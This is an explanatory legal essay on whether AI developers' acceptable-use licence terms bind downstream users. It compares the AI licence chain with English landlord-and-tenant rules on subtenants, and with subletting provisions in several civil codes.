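# Whether acceptable-use terms on AI models bind downstream users: privity, headlease covenants and licence chains

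## The problem in two chains: landlord to subtenant, and developer to end user

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models commonly attach acceptable-use terms, which list things that nobody may do with the model. Most lists forbid uses such as fraud, harassment and malware, and some forbid use for whole lines of work, such as medical or legal advice. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman compared the lists of 30 developers in 2024. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other people can adapt to particular tasks. Klyman explains that developers make such a list binding by writing it into a licence for the model or into the terms of service of an online product.

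Either document applies most clearly to a person who deals with the developer, and many users of a model never do. One company downloads the model and adapts it, another builds a product on the adapted version, and a hospital buys the product without ever seeing the developer's terms. Whether those terms bind the hospital is a question of contract, property and copyright law that courts have rarely had to answer. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought money or an injunction for a breach. Despite the limited case law, such terms already figure in policy debate. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether openly released models could make AI less fair in fields such as health care and housing, Meta cited the acceptable-use policy of its Llama 2 model in its answer.

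English land law has a much older version of the problem. A landlord lets a building on certain terms, and the tenant sublets it to someone who has never dealt with the landlord. Judges and Parliament have worked out the rules for this situation in some detail, and most of the vocabulary for the AI cases comes from those rules.

### Privity of contract

Under the rule of privity of contract, a contract binds only its parties and, with exceptions, only they can enforce it. *Privity of Contract* (1991), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, treats these two halves of the rule very differently.

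Under the half of the privity rule that concerns burdens, two people cannot put a duty on a third by agreeing between themselves. If a buyer promises a bookseller never to lend a book, a friend who borrows it has made no such promise, so the friend owes the bookseller nothing under that contract. The Law Commission thought this half sound and noted that it had attracted no substantial criticism.

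The half that concerns benefits has been more disputed. In *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861) the fathers of a bride and groom agreed to pay the groom a sum of money. When the bride's father did not pay, the groom sued and lost because he had given nothing in return for the promise. Earlier courts had sometimes allowed such claims. In *Dutton v Poole* (1678) a son promised his father £1,000 for his sister if the father would leave a wood standing, and the sister recovered the money although the promise was not made to her. Twentieth-century judges criticised the rule in *Tweddle*, which Lord Diplock called "an anachronistic shortcoming".

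Parliament eventually reformed only the part of the privity rule that concerns benefits. Under section 1 of the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, a person outside a contract may enforce one of its terms if the contract expressly allows it. The outsider may also enforce a term that purports to confer a benefit on them, unless it appears that the parties did not intend this. Either way, the contract must expressly identify the outsider. The section does not let the parties impose a duty on an outsider.

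This asymmetry matters in any chain of contracts. The user at the bottom is not a party to the top contract and can point to the rule about burdens. The owner at the top is not a party to the bottom contract, but may be able to claim the benefit of a promise the user made in it. A lawyer for the owner will therefore usually want to focus on the bottom contract.

### The shop: assignment and subletting

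A lease is a contract that also creates an estate, a right in the land itself that lasts for a defined period and that the tenant can usually pass on. The Law Commission's *Landlord and Tenant Law Privity of Contract and Estate* (1988) bases its account of the law on this dual nature. The promises in a lease are called covenants.

Suppose Lund owns a shop and lets it to Tate for ten years. In the lease, Tate promises not to sell alcohol there and to keep the shop in repair. The alcohol ban is a restrictive covenant, a promise not to use property in a stated way. The repairing duty is a positive covenant because it requires Tate to do something and pay for it.

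After three years Tate wants to move out. Tate could assign the lease, which means transferring all seven remaining years to Ames, who then becomes Lund's tenant under the original lease. Or Tate could sublet by granting Shaw a shorter lease of, say, five years. Tate would remain Lund's tenant under the original lease, now called the headlease, and become Shaw's landlord under the sublease. When Shaw's five years run out, the shop returns to Tate, who has two years left.

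Those two years make it a sublease, whatever the document is called. In *Milmo v Carreras* (1946), the parties plainly understood their document to be an underlease (another word for a sublease), but it lasted at least as long as the tenant's own lease. The court treated it as an assignment because the tenant had kept no part of the lease. Lord Greene said such a tenant becomes "a stranger to the land".

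The difference matters because of a second kind of privity, privity of estate, which is the relation between the current landlord and the current tenant of the same lease. The Law Commission's *Commercial Leasehold* (2026) gives the example of a lease granted on 1 January at £1,000 a month. The tenant assigns the lease on 15 January, and the assignee fails to pay the rent due on 1 February. The landlord can sue the assignee for the rent, even though they never made an agreement with each other, because they are now landlord and tenant of the same lease. For leases granted since the start of 1996, the Landlord and Tenant (Covenants) Act 1995 has replaced this doctrine with a statutory scheme, though the Law Commission says the scheme's rule on assignees largely reflects the old one.

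So Ames, who never signed Lund's lease, would still be liable to Lund under it. Shaw, however, holds a different lease from a different landlord, so Shaw has no privity of estate with Lund. They also have no contract, unless Shaw has separately promised Lund something, as head landlords sometimes require. Indian law, which shares this common-law inheritance, has the same rule. A judgment on the case-law site Indian Kanoon quotes Mulla's treatise on the Transfer of Property Act 1882 for the proposition that a head landlord and a subtenant have neither privity of contract nor privity of estate, and that the subtenant does not owe the head landlord rent.

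Tate's liability also depends on whether Tate assigns or sublets. Assigning a lease granted today normally releases the outgoing tenant from its covenants. A tenant who sublets stays fully liable to the landlord for the rest of the term, though the Law Commission observed in 1988 that such a tenant keeps closer control over the occupier.

The "touch and concern" test determines whether a covenant relates closely enough to the land to pass to an assignee of the lease or of the landlord's interest, though it no longer decides this for leases within the 1995 scheme. Covenants about repair and use ordinarily meet the test, but that does not make a ban on selling alcohol bind whoever runs the shop. The test only identifies which covenants pass where there is privity of estate, and there is none between Lund and Shaw. If Shaw has to obey the ban, it must be because of some other rule. Treating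 a subtenant like an assignee is a common mistake and an easy one to make. A footnote in the Law Commission's own 1991 paper gives, as an example of privity of estate, a tenant who assigns a lease "to a sub-lessee", which should read "assignee".

Suppose Shaw opens a wine counter and leaves the roof leaking. Lund has both kinds of privity with Tate, so the question there is how much a claim against Tate is worth when only Shaw can stop the sales or reach the roof. Shaw's obligations to Tate depend on the sublease, which may repeat both of Tate's promises or neither. If it repeats them, can Lund rely on promises that Shaw made to Tate? Estates Gazette's *Amsprop Trading Ltd v Harris Distribution Ltd and another* reports a head landlord's claim on the covenants in an underlease, against both the original subtenant and the person who later took over the underlease. Lund and Shaw have neither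 kind of privity with each other, so it also matters whether any other rule lets Lund shut the wine counter, and whether that rule would make Shaw mend the roof too.

### The diagnostic model: licences, weights and access

AI developers grant licences rather than leases. A licence gives less than a lease, because it is only permission to do what would otherwise infringe somebody's right. A walker who has the farmer's leave to cross a field, for example, has a licence. A licence may come with a contract, which binds the holder to a promise. Without a contract, a holder who goes beyond the permission has broken no promise, and the owner's complaint is trespass or copyright infringement. A licence therefore needs a right behind it. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright does not cover most of what AI developers supply, "making it unclear whether there is even anything to be licensed".

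A licence to use land also gives its holder no estate to pass on. In *London Borough of Islington v Green & Anor* (2005), a council had licensed a house to Patchwork, a housing association, for use as temporary accommodation. Patchwork allowed a Mr O'Shea to live there. When the council ended Patchwork's licence and asked for the house back, O'Shea argued that the council had to honour his tenancy because it had agreed that Patchwork could house people there. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because Patchwork had no estate in the house to give him and the council had not consented to tenancies that would bind it by agreeing to people being housed there.

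Permission to use software and other copyable things can reach a person further down the chain by two routes. In a sublicence, a licensee grants permission to the next person, using a power that the original licensor has given it. As in a sublease, the newcomer deals with the middleman. In a direct licence, the developer offers the same permission directly to every recipient, however the copy reached them, so a person may receive a file from one company and the permission to use it from another. Land law has no everyday equivalent of the direct licence. The route affects whom the newcomer has dealt with, and so which half of the privity rule applies.

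A developer's control over users also depends on how it supplies the model. A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers. With access through an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers' programs send requests to the model and get answers back. This gives the developer practical control over its direct customers, because it can limit their queries or close their accounts. A developer that has published its weights lacks this control, and Henderson and Lemley report that no reliable technical means existed to stop people from modifying released weights for harmful ends. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey, 12 had openly released the weights of their main models and 18 had not.

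The two modes can occur in one chain, since anyone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own servers and sell access. The Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, forbade this in the licence for its Falcon 180B model.

In the second chain, Dunmore, a developer, publishes the weights of a general-purpose model under a licence that forbids using it to diagnose patients without a clinician's supervision. This ban is realistic, since 8 of the 30 policies that Klyman read excluded fields such as medical, legal and financial advice, both for professionals and for organisations that give informal advice. Finch downloads the weights, fine-tunes them (trains them further on a narrower body of material, here clinical notes) and publishes the result. Appleby, a deployer (a company that puts a model to work in a product), downloads Finch's version, runs it on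 its own servers and builds a symptom-checking app. Carrow, a clinic where nobody has heard of Dunmore, subscribes to the app and lets it diagnose patients without a clinician's supervision.

| Link | What changes hands | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Dunmore to Finch | The original weights, with Dunmore's licence | Did Finch make a contract by downloading the file, or did it only receive a permission? Must it pass the ban on? |
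| Finch to Appleby | The adapted weights | Does Appleby's permission come from Finch or from Dunmore, and does the ban still cover weights that Finch has changed? |
| Appleby to Carrow | Use of the app, but no copy of the weights | What did Carrow promise Appleby, and can Dunmore enforce that promise? |
| Dunmore to Carrow | Nothing | Does unsupervised diagnosis infringe any right of Dunmore's, or break any duty that Carrow owes to Dunmore? |

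In a variant of the chain, Dunmore never publishes the weights. Finch fine-tunes the model on Dunmore's servers, Appleby's app sends each patient's symptoms there through the API, and Dunmore can cut the connection. That gives Dunmore practical power over Carrow, but it may not give Dunmore a legal claim. Another company may also stand between Dunmore and its first customer, because developers often distribute models through cloud providers under individually negotiated contracts. Klyman could not establish how far those contracts alter the published terms.

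Carrow's position resembles Shaw's, but the two chains differ in ways that affect every link. Henderson and Lemley begin their article by asking whether someone who does not own a thing can still control what others do with it after handing it over. They suggest that people who think in terms of land tend to say yes, often because they assume that whoever handed the thing over owned it, while people who think in terms of information tend to say no. Lund owns the shop, but Dunmore may have no legal property right in the weights. The shop will also return to Lund when the lease ends, whereas Dunmore's file may end up on thousands of machines whose owners do not have to return it.

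## How headlease covenants reach subtenants in England

Shaw has neither a contract nor privity of estate with Lund, so Lund needs some other rule to stop the wine sales or get the roof mended. English law has several, which depend on whether the promise restricts use of the shop or requires spending money, what Shaw knew or signed, and whether Lund still holds an interest that the promise protects. A developer such as Dunmore may be able to show only some of these things about a remote user.

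### Covenants that pass to an assignee

The rules on remote parties began with assignees, who do have privity of estate with the landlord. The difficulty was deciding which promises passed with the lease. Abbot, in *Covenants in a Lease Which Run with the Land*, traces the problem to the English Reformation. After Henry VIII broke with the Pope, the Crown took the lands of many monasteries and granted them to new owners. Much of this land was already leased, and the new owners could not enforce the leases because they had not been parties to them. A statute of 1540 therefore gave anyone who acquired a landlord's interest the remedies the original landlord would have had against tenants and their assignees. Abbot thought its wording was perhaps wide enough to cover almost any promise in a lease.

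In *Spencer's Case* (1583) the judges read the statute more narrowly. A tenant had promised to build a brick wall on the land, and the lease then passed by two assignments to Clark, who never built it. According to the resolutions that Abbot reprints, a promise about something already on the land, such as repairing a house, binds an assignee automatically. A promise to make something new there, such as a wall, binds an assignee only if the tenant made it expressly on behalf of assignees too. A promise that "doth not touch or concern" the land never binds an assignee, whatever its wording. The judges gave the examples of promising to build a house on the landlord's other land and to pay money to a stranger. Lawyers have doubted what the court decided about Clark, but "touch or concern" became the test.

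The promise in *Congleton v Pattison* (1808) failed this test. A tenant had promised, on behalf of assignees as well, not to employ workers from other parishes on the premises. Lord Ellenborough held that an assignee could ignore the promise, because where the workers lived affected neither the quality or value of the land nor the way anyone occupied it. The judgment, available on BAILII, contrasts this with an earlier case in which a tenant's promise to live constantly on the premises did bind an assignee. The two promises look similar, and the line between them is hard to draw with confidence.

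The House of Lords, then the highest court, restated the test in 1988 in *P & A Swift Investments v Combined English Stores Group*. A subtenant of premises in Lime Street, Liverpool, had stopped paying rent. Its parent company had guaranteed the rent in the underlease, but the landlord had since transferred its interest to a new owner without mentioning the guarantee. The parent argued that it owed the new owner nothing. Lord Oliver held that it owed the £4,250 of arrears because the guarantee, like the promise to pay rent, touched and concerned the land.

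Lord Oliver's working test has four parts. First, the covenant must benefit only whoever is landlord at the time, and must stop benefiting that person once it is separated from the landlord's interest. Lord Oliver took this idea from an 1823 judgment in which Best J called a promise collateral if it would benefit the landlord whether or not the landlord still owned the property. If Tate had promised to paint Lund's own house, Lund would want that done even after selling the shop, so the promise would fail this part of the test.

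Second, the covenant must affect the nature, quality or value of the landlord's land, or its "mode of user" (the way people use it). The alcohol ban affects the way people use the shop, and the repairing duty affects its quality and value. Commercial ties can also meet this test. Estates Gazette reports that in *Caerns Motor Services v Texaco*, the court held that promises tying a filling station to Texaco's petrol affected the use of the land, whether or not the landlord's identity mattered commercially to the tenant.

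The third limb excludes a covenant that the parties expressed to be personal, either because the tenant gave it only to one particular landlord or because it covers the obligations of only one particular tenant. Under the fourth, a promise to pay money can touch and concern the land if it meets the other conditions and is connected with something to be done on or in relation to the land. This answers an objection from counsel. A promise to pay an annuity to whoever owns a field makes the field more valuable, but the payment is unconnected with anything that happens there. Lord Oliver did not claim that the test was exhaustive, and he quoted an earlier judge who had called the established rules "purely arbitrary" and most of the distinctions illogical.

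Parliament dropped the test for most leases granted on or after 1 January 1996. Under section 2 of the *Landlord and Tenant (Covenants) Act 1995*, a covenant can pass whether or not it relates to the subject matter of the lease. Section 3 attaches every landlord's and tenant's covenant to the premises and makes it bind an assignee. Apart from a few covenants under housing statutes, the only covenants excluded because of their content or wording are those the parties expressed, "in whatever terms", to be personal. Section 3 also abolished the rule about walls not yet built and prevents an assignee from relying on a waiver personal to the previous tenant. If Lund had told Tate that Tate alone could sell beer, the alcohol ban would still bind Ames in full.

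A promise like the one in *Congleton* would therefore bind an assignee today. But these provisions on assignment do not apply to Shaw, because Shaw took a new lease from Tate rather than an assignment of Tate's lease.

### Restrictive covenants in equity

The older way to enforce a headlease covenant against a subtenant comes from equity, the body of rules that the Lord Chancellor's court developed alongside the common law. Equity's typical remedy is an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The leading case, *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), concerned the sale of a garden, not a lease.

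In 1808 Tulk sold the garden in Leicester Square, London, to Elms and kept several of the houses around it. Elms promised, for himself and his heirs and assigns, to keep the garden and its railings in repair and "uncovered with any buildings". The garden passed through several owners to Moxhay, whose deed contained no such promise. Moxhay admitted he had known of Elms's promise but claimed the right to build. His lawyer argued that the promise did not run with the land, so it could not bind a later buyer.

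Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, thought this was irrelevant. He asked whether Moxhay should be allowed to use the land in a way inconsistent with a contract he knew about when he bought it. Elms would have paid less for the garden because of the promise. If a buyer from Elms could ignore it, Elms could have resold the garden the next day at a higher price, and nobody could sell part of their land without risking the value of the rest. Lord Cottenham kept the injunction in place without hearing from Tulk's lawyers.

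On that reasoning, knowledge seems to be enough, but later judges added conditions. Two of the main ones are that the covenant must restrict the use of land and that it must benefit land belonging to the person who receives the promise. Gasztowicz, a barrister writing in the *New Law Journal* in 2019, points out that neither formed part of Lord Cottenham's reasoning, though both fit the facts.

Courts look at what a covenant requires in substance. Elms's promise to "keep and maintain" the garden was positive in form, but the injunction only stopped Moxhay from using the garden as anything except an open pleasure ground and did not require work on the railings. A covenant may also fail despite negative wording. If Tate had promised "not to let the roof leak", for example, keeping the promise would require paying for repairs.

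The benefited land in *Tulk* was the group of houses that Tulk had kept. Lund does not need to own the shop next door, because courts accept the landlord's reversion, the right to have the premises back when the lease ends, as the interest that a headlease covenant protects. In *Swift* the House of Lords similarly rejected an argument that a landlord's interest in let premises was not "land" to which the benefit of a covenant could attach. This makes practical sense because Lund will get the shop back, and what happens there in the meantime affects its value.

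A later party has notice of a covenant if it knew of the covenant or would have discovered it through reasonable inquiries. Shaw knows that Tate is only a tenant, so Shaw would naturally ask what Tate's lease allows. In *Hemingway Securities v Dunraven* (1994), a tenant had sublet without the landlord's consent, in breach of the headlease. Jacob J found that the subtenant had notice of the covenant against subletting, treated it as a restrictive covenant under *Tulk*, and ordered the subtenant to surrender the sublease. This was a fairly generous reading of "restrictive", because the covenant limited what the tenant could do with the lease more than how anyone used the building. Jacob J also held that the subtenant had induced the tenant to break its contract, which was a separate basis for the order.

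Lund's alcohol ban is a much more ordinary restriction on use. If Shaw had notice of it, Lund can ask for an injunction against the wine counter even if Tate left the ban out of the sublease. Lund cannot enforce the repairing duty against Shaw this way, even if Shaw knew about it.

### Why the line falls between bans and duties to act

The House of Lords gave its fullest modern explanation of this difference in *Rhone v Stephens* (1994). The roof of Walford House extended over part of the cottage next door. When the owner of the house sold the cottage in 1960, he promised, for himself and later owners of the house, to keep that part of the roof watertight. Both properties changed hands and the roof fell into disrepair. The trial judge awarded damages to the cottage's new owners, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and the Lords agreed with the reversal.

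Lord Templeman explained that a restrictive covenant removes a right from the property itself. When Elms bought the garden, he did not acquire the right to build on it, so no later buyer could acquire that right from him. An injunction against building therefore deprives a later buyer of nothing. A duty to repair, by contrast, leaves all the owner's rights in place and requires the owner to spend money. As Farwell J put it in 1906, "the land cannot spend money on improving itself". Enforcing the duty against a later owner would hold that person to someone else's contract, which the privity rule forbids.

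The explanation fits Lund's shop. Tate never had the right to sell alcohol there, so Tate could not give that right to Shaw. No similar argument would require Shaw to repair the roof.

But this explanation does not fully account for the earlier cases. Lord Cottenham's point about price applies to positive promises as well as negative ones, because a buyer who escapes a repairing duty also gets a bargain. For some years judges extended *Tulk* to positive covenants. In 1868 a court made the buyer of land below sea level contribute to the cost of a sea wall, and in 1876 another judge enforced a promise to build a pump and reservoir and supply water to nearby houses. The Court of Appeal ended this in 1881. Cotton LJ objected that a repairing covenant could be enforced only by making the owner "put his hand into his pocket". In *Austerberry v Oldham Corporation* (1885) the same court refused to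 make the new owners of a road keep it in repair.

Critics have attacked the resulting law for decades. In 1965 a committee under Lord Wilberforce recommended that positive covenants intended to benefit specified land should bind later owners, and a 1971 Law Commission paper described the law on positive rights as illogical and uncertain. Lord Templeman set out these criticisms in *Rhone* and remarked that "Nothing has been done". But he declined to overrule *Austerberry*, partly because people had bought and sold land relying on it for more than a century. He also pointed to problems with leases, where positive covenants do bind assignees. Some tenants at the end of 99-year leases faced the cost of restoring buildings that had decayed through wars and economic depression, and Parliament had to intervene to stop them losing their homes.

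That practical argument is, if anything, stronger for a subtenant. Tate agreed to repair the shop in return for ten years' use of it. If Tate's duty passed automatically to Shaw, Shaw might have to pay for a new roof that would long outlast a five-year sublease, even if the rent Shaw had agreed made no allowance for that cost.

The cottage owners in *Rhone* also argued that anyone who takes a benefit under a deed must accept the burdens in it. The courts apply a limited version of this principle. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1957) a house owner who wanted to use an estate's private roads and sewers had to pay a share of their upkeep. Lord Templeman accepted that decision but confined the principle to burdens relevant to exercising the right in question. The owner in *Halsall* could, at least in theory, have given up the right and avoided paying. In *Rhone* the two buildings supported each other,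 and no one could withdraw that support because of a leaking roof. So occupying the shop does not in itself commit Shaw to the repairs that Tate promised Lund.

### Section 3(5) of the 1995 Act

For headleases within the 1995 Act, Lund has a statutory route that is similar to the equitable one but easier to use. Under section 3(5), a landlord can enforce a covenant "restrictive of the user of land" against an assignee and against "any other person who is the owner or occupier" of the premises. That covers a subtenant such as Shaw and, on its wording, someone occupying the shop without a lease. The headlease does not have to mention such people. The subsection does not require notice either, though section 3(6) preserves the statutes that make some covenants unenforceable unless they are registered.

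Whether section 3 applies depends on the date of the lease containing the covenant, and it does not apply to leases granted before 1996. If another landlord let a building in 1990 for 99 years and the tenant granted a new sublease tomorrow, the head landlord would still have to rely on *Tulk* to enforce a restriction in the headlease against the subtenant.

Section 3(5) also partly preserves the old distinction between promises about the land and promises about other matters. A ban on employing outsiders would now pass to an assignee, contrary to Lord Ellenborough's view. But to enforce the ban against a subtenant, the landlord would have to show that it restricts the use of land. Lord Ellenborough's reasons for saying that it did not affect how anyone occupied the premises would then be good reasons to find for the subtenant.

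The main authority on the subsection's limits is *Oceanic Village v United Attractions*, a 1999 case about County Hall in London. In 1997 the landlord let part of the building to Oceanic as a gift shop for the London Aquarium, and promised not to permit any other gift shop there except in a hotel. The next year the landlord let another part to United Attractions as a football hall of fame, without any such restriction. About a tenth of United's space became a shop selling mainly football merchandise, with some key rings, mugs and sweets. Oceanic sued United directly.

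Neuberger J held that the football shop was a gift shop within the meaning of Oceanic's lease, but that section 3(5) did not make the restriction bind United. The dispute was over the words "any demised premises" ("demised" means let). Oceanic read them as any premises let by the same landlord, and the judge thought this the more natural meaning if the subsection stood alone. But the same words appear in two other subsections of section 3, where both sides agreed that they meant premises let by the lease in question. Oceanic's reading would also have had odd results, because the restriction might have bound a company that took another part of the building on a 2,000-year lease but not one that bought it outright. Oceanic's lease did not include the football hall, so the subsection did not make the restriction enforceable against United.

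Oceanic also argued that United had known about the restriction before taking its lease. That argument failed because County Hall was registered land, and under the *Land Registration Act 1925* a person who took an interest in registered land was generally bound only by what was on the register. Oceanic could not have entered the restriction on the register by an ordinary notice, because the Act excluded covenants between landlord and tenant. The judge called this unsatisfactory, though he thought Oceanic could have asked the landlord to agree to another kind of entry. Parliament has since replaced the Act.

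A landlord can still enforce restrictions on the use of the premises it has let. Neuberger J thought it "vital" that section 3(5) should cover covenants by tenants, and called the subsection a fundamental part of the Act's scheme. If Lund's headlease dates from 1996 or later, Lund can enforce the alcohol ban against Shaw in the shop. But if Shaw also rents the cellar next door from Lund under a separate lease with no such ban, the headlease of the shop does not stop Shaw from selling wine in the cellar. A duty to mend the roof does not restrict use, so section 3(5), like *Tulk*, does not help Lund enforce it against Shaw.

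### Suing on the subtenant's own covenants

Shaw may well have promised to keep the roof in repair, but that promise would have been made to Tate. A head landlord tried to enforce such a promise in *Amsprop Trading v Harris Distribution*. Keddie, the tenant of a warehouse in Basildon, Essex, had sublet it to Harris, which later assigned the underlease to another company. The underlease allowed both Keddie and the "Superior Landlords" to inspect the warehouse and demand repairs. If the subtenant did not carry them out within three months, either could do the work and recover the cost. Amsprop Trading, which had acquired the head landlord's interest, served notice demanding repairs in February 1996 and then sued Harris and the assignee.

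The superior landlord's lawyer accepted that his client had no privity with either company and needed a statute to sue. He relied on section 56 of the *Law of Property Act 1925*, under which a person may take the benefit of a covenant about land "although he may not be named as a party" to the document. In the 1950s Lord Denning had read the section as allowing outsiders to sue on property contracts made for their benefit. If he was right, a mention of the superior landlords might have been enough to let his client sue.

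Neuberger J rejected the claim. He reasoned that the repair clauses made sense without giving the head landlord a right to sue. Keddie owed similar duties under the headlease, and mentioning the superior landlords in the underlease ensured that it could pass the work and its cost on to Harris. The clause therefore protected Keddie, the tenant in the middle, even though it appeared to benefit the head landlord.

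The judge also relied on the narrower reading of section 56 that most of the House of Lords had favoured over Lord Denning's in *Beswick v Beswick* (1967). On that reading, an outsider can use the section only if the document purports to make the covenant with them, not merely for their benefit. The underlease in *Amsprop* began its list of promises with "The Tenants hereby covenant with the Landlords" and defined the landlords as Keddie and its successors, so it did not purport to make the covenants with the head landlord.

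The surrounding documents supported the same conclusion. The repair clause allowed the cost to be recovered as if it were rent under the underlease, and the head landlord had no right to collect that rent. When the head landlord permitted Keddie to sublet, its only special requirement was that Harris promise Keddie not to pass the premises on without the head landlord's consent. Keddie had to promise to enforce that restriction. The head landlord evidently meant to have Keddie control Harris, relying on its power to forfeit (terminate) the headlease if Keddie failed to do so.

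The claim against the assignee had a further weakness. The judge said that even if Harris had owed the repairs directly to the head landlord, the assignee would not have, because it had privity of estate only with Keddie. Lund would face the same difficulties in suing Shaw under section 56. The later Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives a head landlord another way to claim the benefit of a sublease.

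### A direct covenant with the head landlord

Lund can avoid all these difficulties by getting a promise directly from Shaw. Many leases forbid subletting without the landlord's consent. Before consenting, Lund can require Shaw to sign a deed promising Lund to observe the covenants in the headlease. Lund and Shaw then have their own contract, so Lund can sue Shaw over both the wine and the roof, and it no longer matters whether a promise is negative or positive.

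The head landlord in *Amsprop* had this opportunity in 1987. It required Keddie to make the underlease subject to the covenants in the headlease, except the covenant to pay rent, but it did not ask Harris to promise it anything directly. As a result, it later had no claim against Harris for the repairs.

A subtenant's direct promise to the head landlord also guards against changes that the tenant and subtenant make between themselves. Estates Gazette reports a dispute about a 25-year lease that allowed underletting only on stipulated terms. The tenant planned to grant an underlease on those terms and to sign a separate deed alongside it that would let the subtenant do less than the underlease required and would indemnify the subtenant. Such a deed can release a subtenant from promises made to the tenant, but not from a promise made to the head landlord, who has not signed it.

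Lund's power to ask for a direct covenant depends on the headlease. If the headlease allows Tate to sublet freely, Shaw has no reason to sign anything for Lund. If it requires Lund's consent but forbids Lund to withhold it unreasonably, as the lease in that dispute did, Tate may argue that a new demand is unreasonable. Lund is safer if the headlease requires from the start that any subtenant give a direct covenant.

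The covenant also binds only the person who gives it. If Shaw assigns the sublease, the new subtenant has privity of estate with Tate but has promised Lund nothing. In *Amsprop*, Neuberger J discussed the similar problem of a management company that needs each new tenant to pay its service charges. His answer was to draft the lease so that a tenant must get the assignee to make a fresh promise to the company before assigning. Section 12 of the 1995 Act now allows such promises to pass automatically where the lease itself makes the company responsible for some function at the premises. A head landlord with no such role under the sublease cannot rely on that section and must get each new subtenant to sign a new covenant.

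## Legal systems that give the landlord a direct claim against the subtenant

In several other countries Lund would not need Shaw's signature, because the civil code, the statute containing most of the country's private law, gives a landlord some claim against a subtenant. These claims are exceptions to a rule much like privity. Under article 1257 of the Spanish Civil Code, for example, contracts take effect only between the parties and their heirs. According to a commentary cited in García García and Yamaguchi (2022), *El subarriendo sobrevenido en las operaciones de sale-and-leaseback*, a landlord and a subtenant could not normally sue each other if the code had no special articles on subletting.

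The codes differ in which duties they let the landlord enforce and in whether the headlease or the sublease defines those duties. The second difference matters whenever Tate has left a headlease duty out of Shaw's sublease.

| Provision | What the landlord can claim from the subtenant | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| France, Civil Code art. 1753 | Rent | Sublease |
| Spain, Civil Code arts. 1551 and 1552; Philippines, Civil Code arts. 1651 and 1652 | Proper use and preservation, and rent | Headlease for use and preservation, sublease for rent |
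| Switzerland, Code of Obligations art. 262(3) | Use within the limits that bind the tenant | Headlease |
| Italy, Civil Code art. 1595 | Rent and all other duties | Sublease |
| Japan, Civil Code art. 613 | All duties | Sublease, up to what the tenant owes under the headlease |
| Germany, Civil Code s. 546(2) | Return of the premises when the headlease ends | The code itself |

### Rent

The French provision dates from 1804 and concerns only money. According to the translation in French Business Law's *Article 1753 of the French Civil Code*, the subtenant is liable to the landlord only up to the rent owed under the sublease "at the time of the seizure". Suppose the shop is in France, Tate owes Lund €3,000, and Shaw owes Tate €2,000. Lund could collect only €2,000 from Shaw, or nothing if Shaw had already paid Tate everything due.

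Shaw could not reduce the claim by pointing to rent paid in advance. Otherwise Tate and Shaw could defeat it by saying that Shaw had paid for the next five years. The exception is for advance payments that the sublease requires or that follow local custom. The English translation mistranslates *l'usage des lieux*, the French phrase for local custom, as "the use of the premises". The matching Spanish article also makes an exception for custom.

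Article 1753 would not help Lund with the wine counter or the roof. If Shaw damaged the shop, Lund could claim against Tate, because under article 1735 a tenant is liable for damage that subtenants cause (original version, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil*, 2024).

### Use and upkeep

Spanish law goes further. Under article 1551, a subtenant owes the landlord proper use and preservation of the property, in the manner the landlord and tenant agreed. The Philippine code has an almost identical article, covering "all acts which refer to the use and preservation of the thing leased". Alburo Law Offices, a Philippine law firm, gives the example of a subtenant who destroys a leased house. The owner can sue the subtenant for damages although the two never made a contract.

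García García and Yamaguchi explain that the words "in the manner agreed" bring whatever the landlord and tenant agreed about preserving the property into the sublease. On this reading, Lund could hold Shaw to the alcohol ban even if the sublease did not mention it. Lund could probably also hold Shaw to the repairing duty, since a promise to repair is an agreement about preservation. The article does not distinguish between bans and duties to act, as English law does.

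Spain and the Philippines have rules specifically for rent. Once a Spanish landlord has demanded payment under article 1552, the subtenant must pay the landlord, and paying the tenant does not clear the debt. In the Philippines, the subtenant's liability is secondary. It arises when the tenant fails to pay, and it cannot exceed the rent due under the sublease (Alburo Law Offices, 2018).

In Switzerland, the landlord's direct claim covers only how the subtenant uses the property. The tenant is liable to the landlord for ensuring that the subtenant uses it only as the tenant could. The English text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* (1911) adds that the landlord "may issue reminders directly to the sub-tenant". The German text beside it is stronger and lets the landlord hold the subtenant directly to the permitted use (*unmittelbar dazu anhalten*).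 Under this article, Lund could therefore act against the wine counter but could not claim rent or repairs from Shaw. The result is close to that of section 3(5) of the English 1995 Act.

### All the duties in the sublease

Article 1595 of the Italian Civil Code lets the landlord claim any rent the subtenant still owes when the landlord sues, and enforce all the subtenant's other obligations under the sublease. In 1977 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, accepted that a landlord could also use the article to sue a subtenant for damage to the property, according to a summary in Confedilizia's *Rapporti tra il conduttore e il subconduttore* (2015).

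The head landlord in *Amsprop* would have been better off under this rule, because Harris had promised Keddie to carry out repairs. But if a tenant leaves a restriction out of the sublease, the landlord cannot use article 1595 to enforce that restriction against the subtenant. Unlike Italian law, Spanish law would supply the missing restriction from the headlease in Lund's case.

Under the Italian article, a judgment between the landlord and the tenant also takes effect against the subtenant, even if the subtenant had no part in the case. An order of the Corte costituzionale, Italy's constitutional court, describes a landlord who won a judgment against a tenant and used it to reclaim premises from someone who had taken over the tenant's business. In 1980 the court in Asti asked whether this was compatible with article 24 of the constitution, which protects the right to a defence.

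Under Japan's article 613, a lawful subtenant owes the landlord the duties in the sublease, up to the limit of the tenant's own duties under the headlease. If Shaw's rent were ¥300,000 a month and Tate's were ¥200,000, Lund could claim no more than ¥200,000 from Shaw. The limit would be the same if the figures were reversed, because Shaw would have agreed to pay only ¥200,000. By the same logic, Lund could enforce the alcohol ban against Shaw only if it appeared in both leases.

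### Return of the premises

The German provision is much narrower. Under section 546(2) of the civil code, a landlord whose tenant has let somebody else use the property can reclaim it from that person once the headlease ends, even if the sublease had years left to run. While the headlease lasts, the subsection gives the landlord no claim against the subtenant for rent, repairs or proper use. If the subtenant misuses the property in that period, the landlord can claim against the tenant, who is responsible under section 540(2) for the subtenant's fault in using it.

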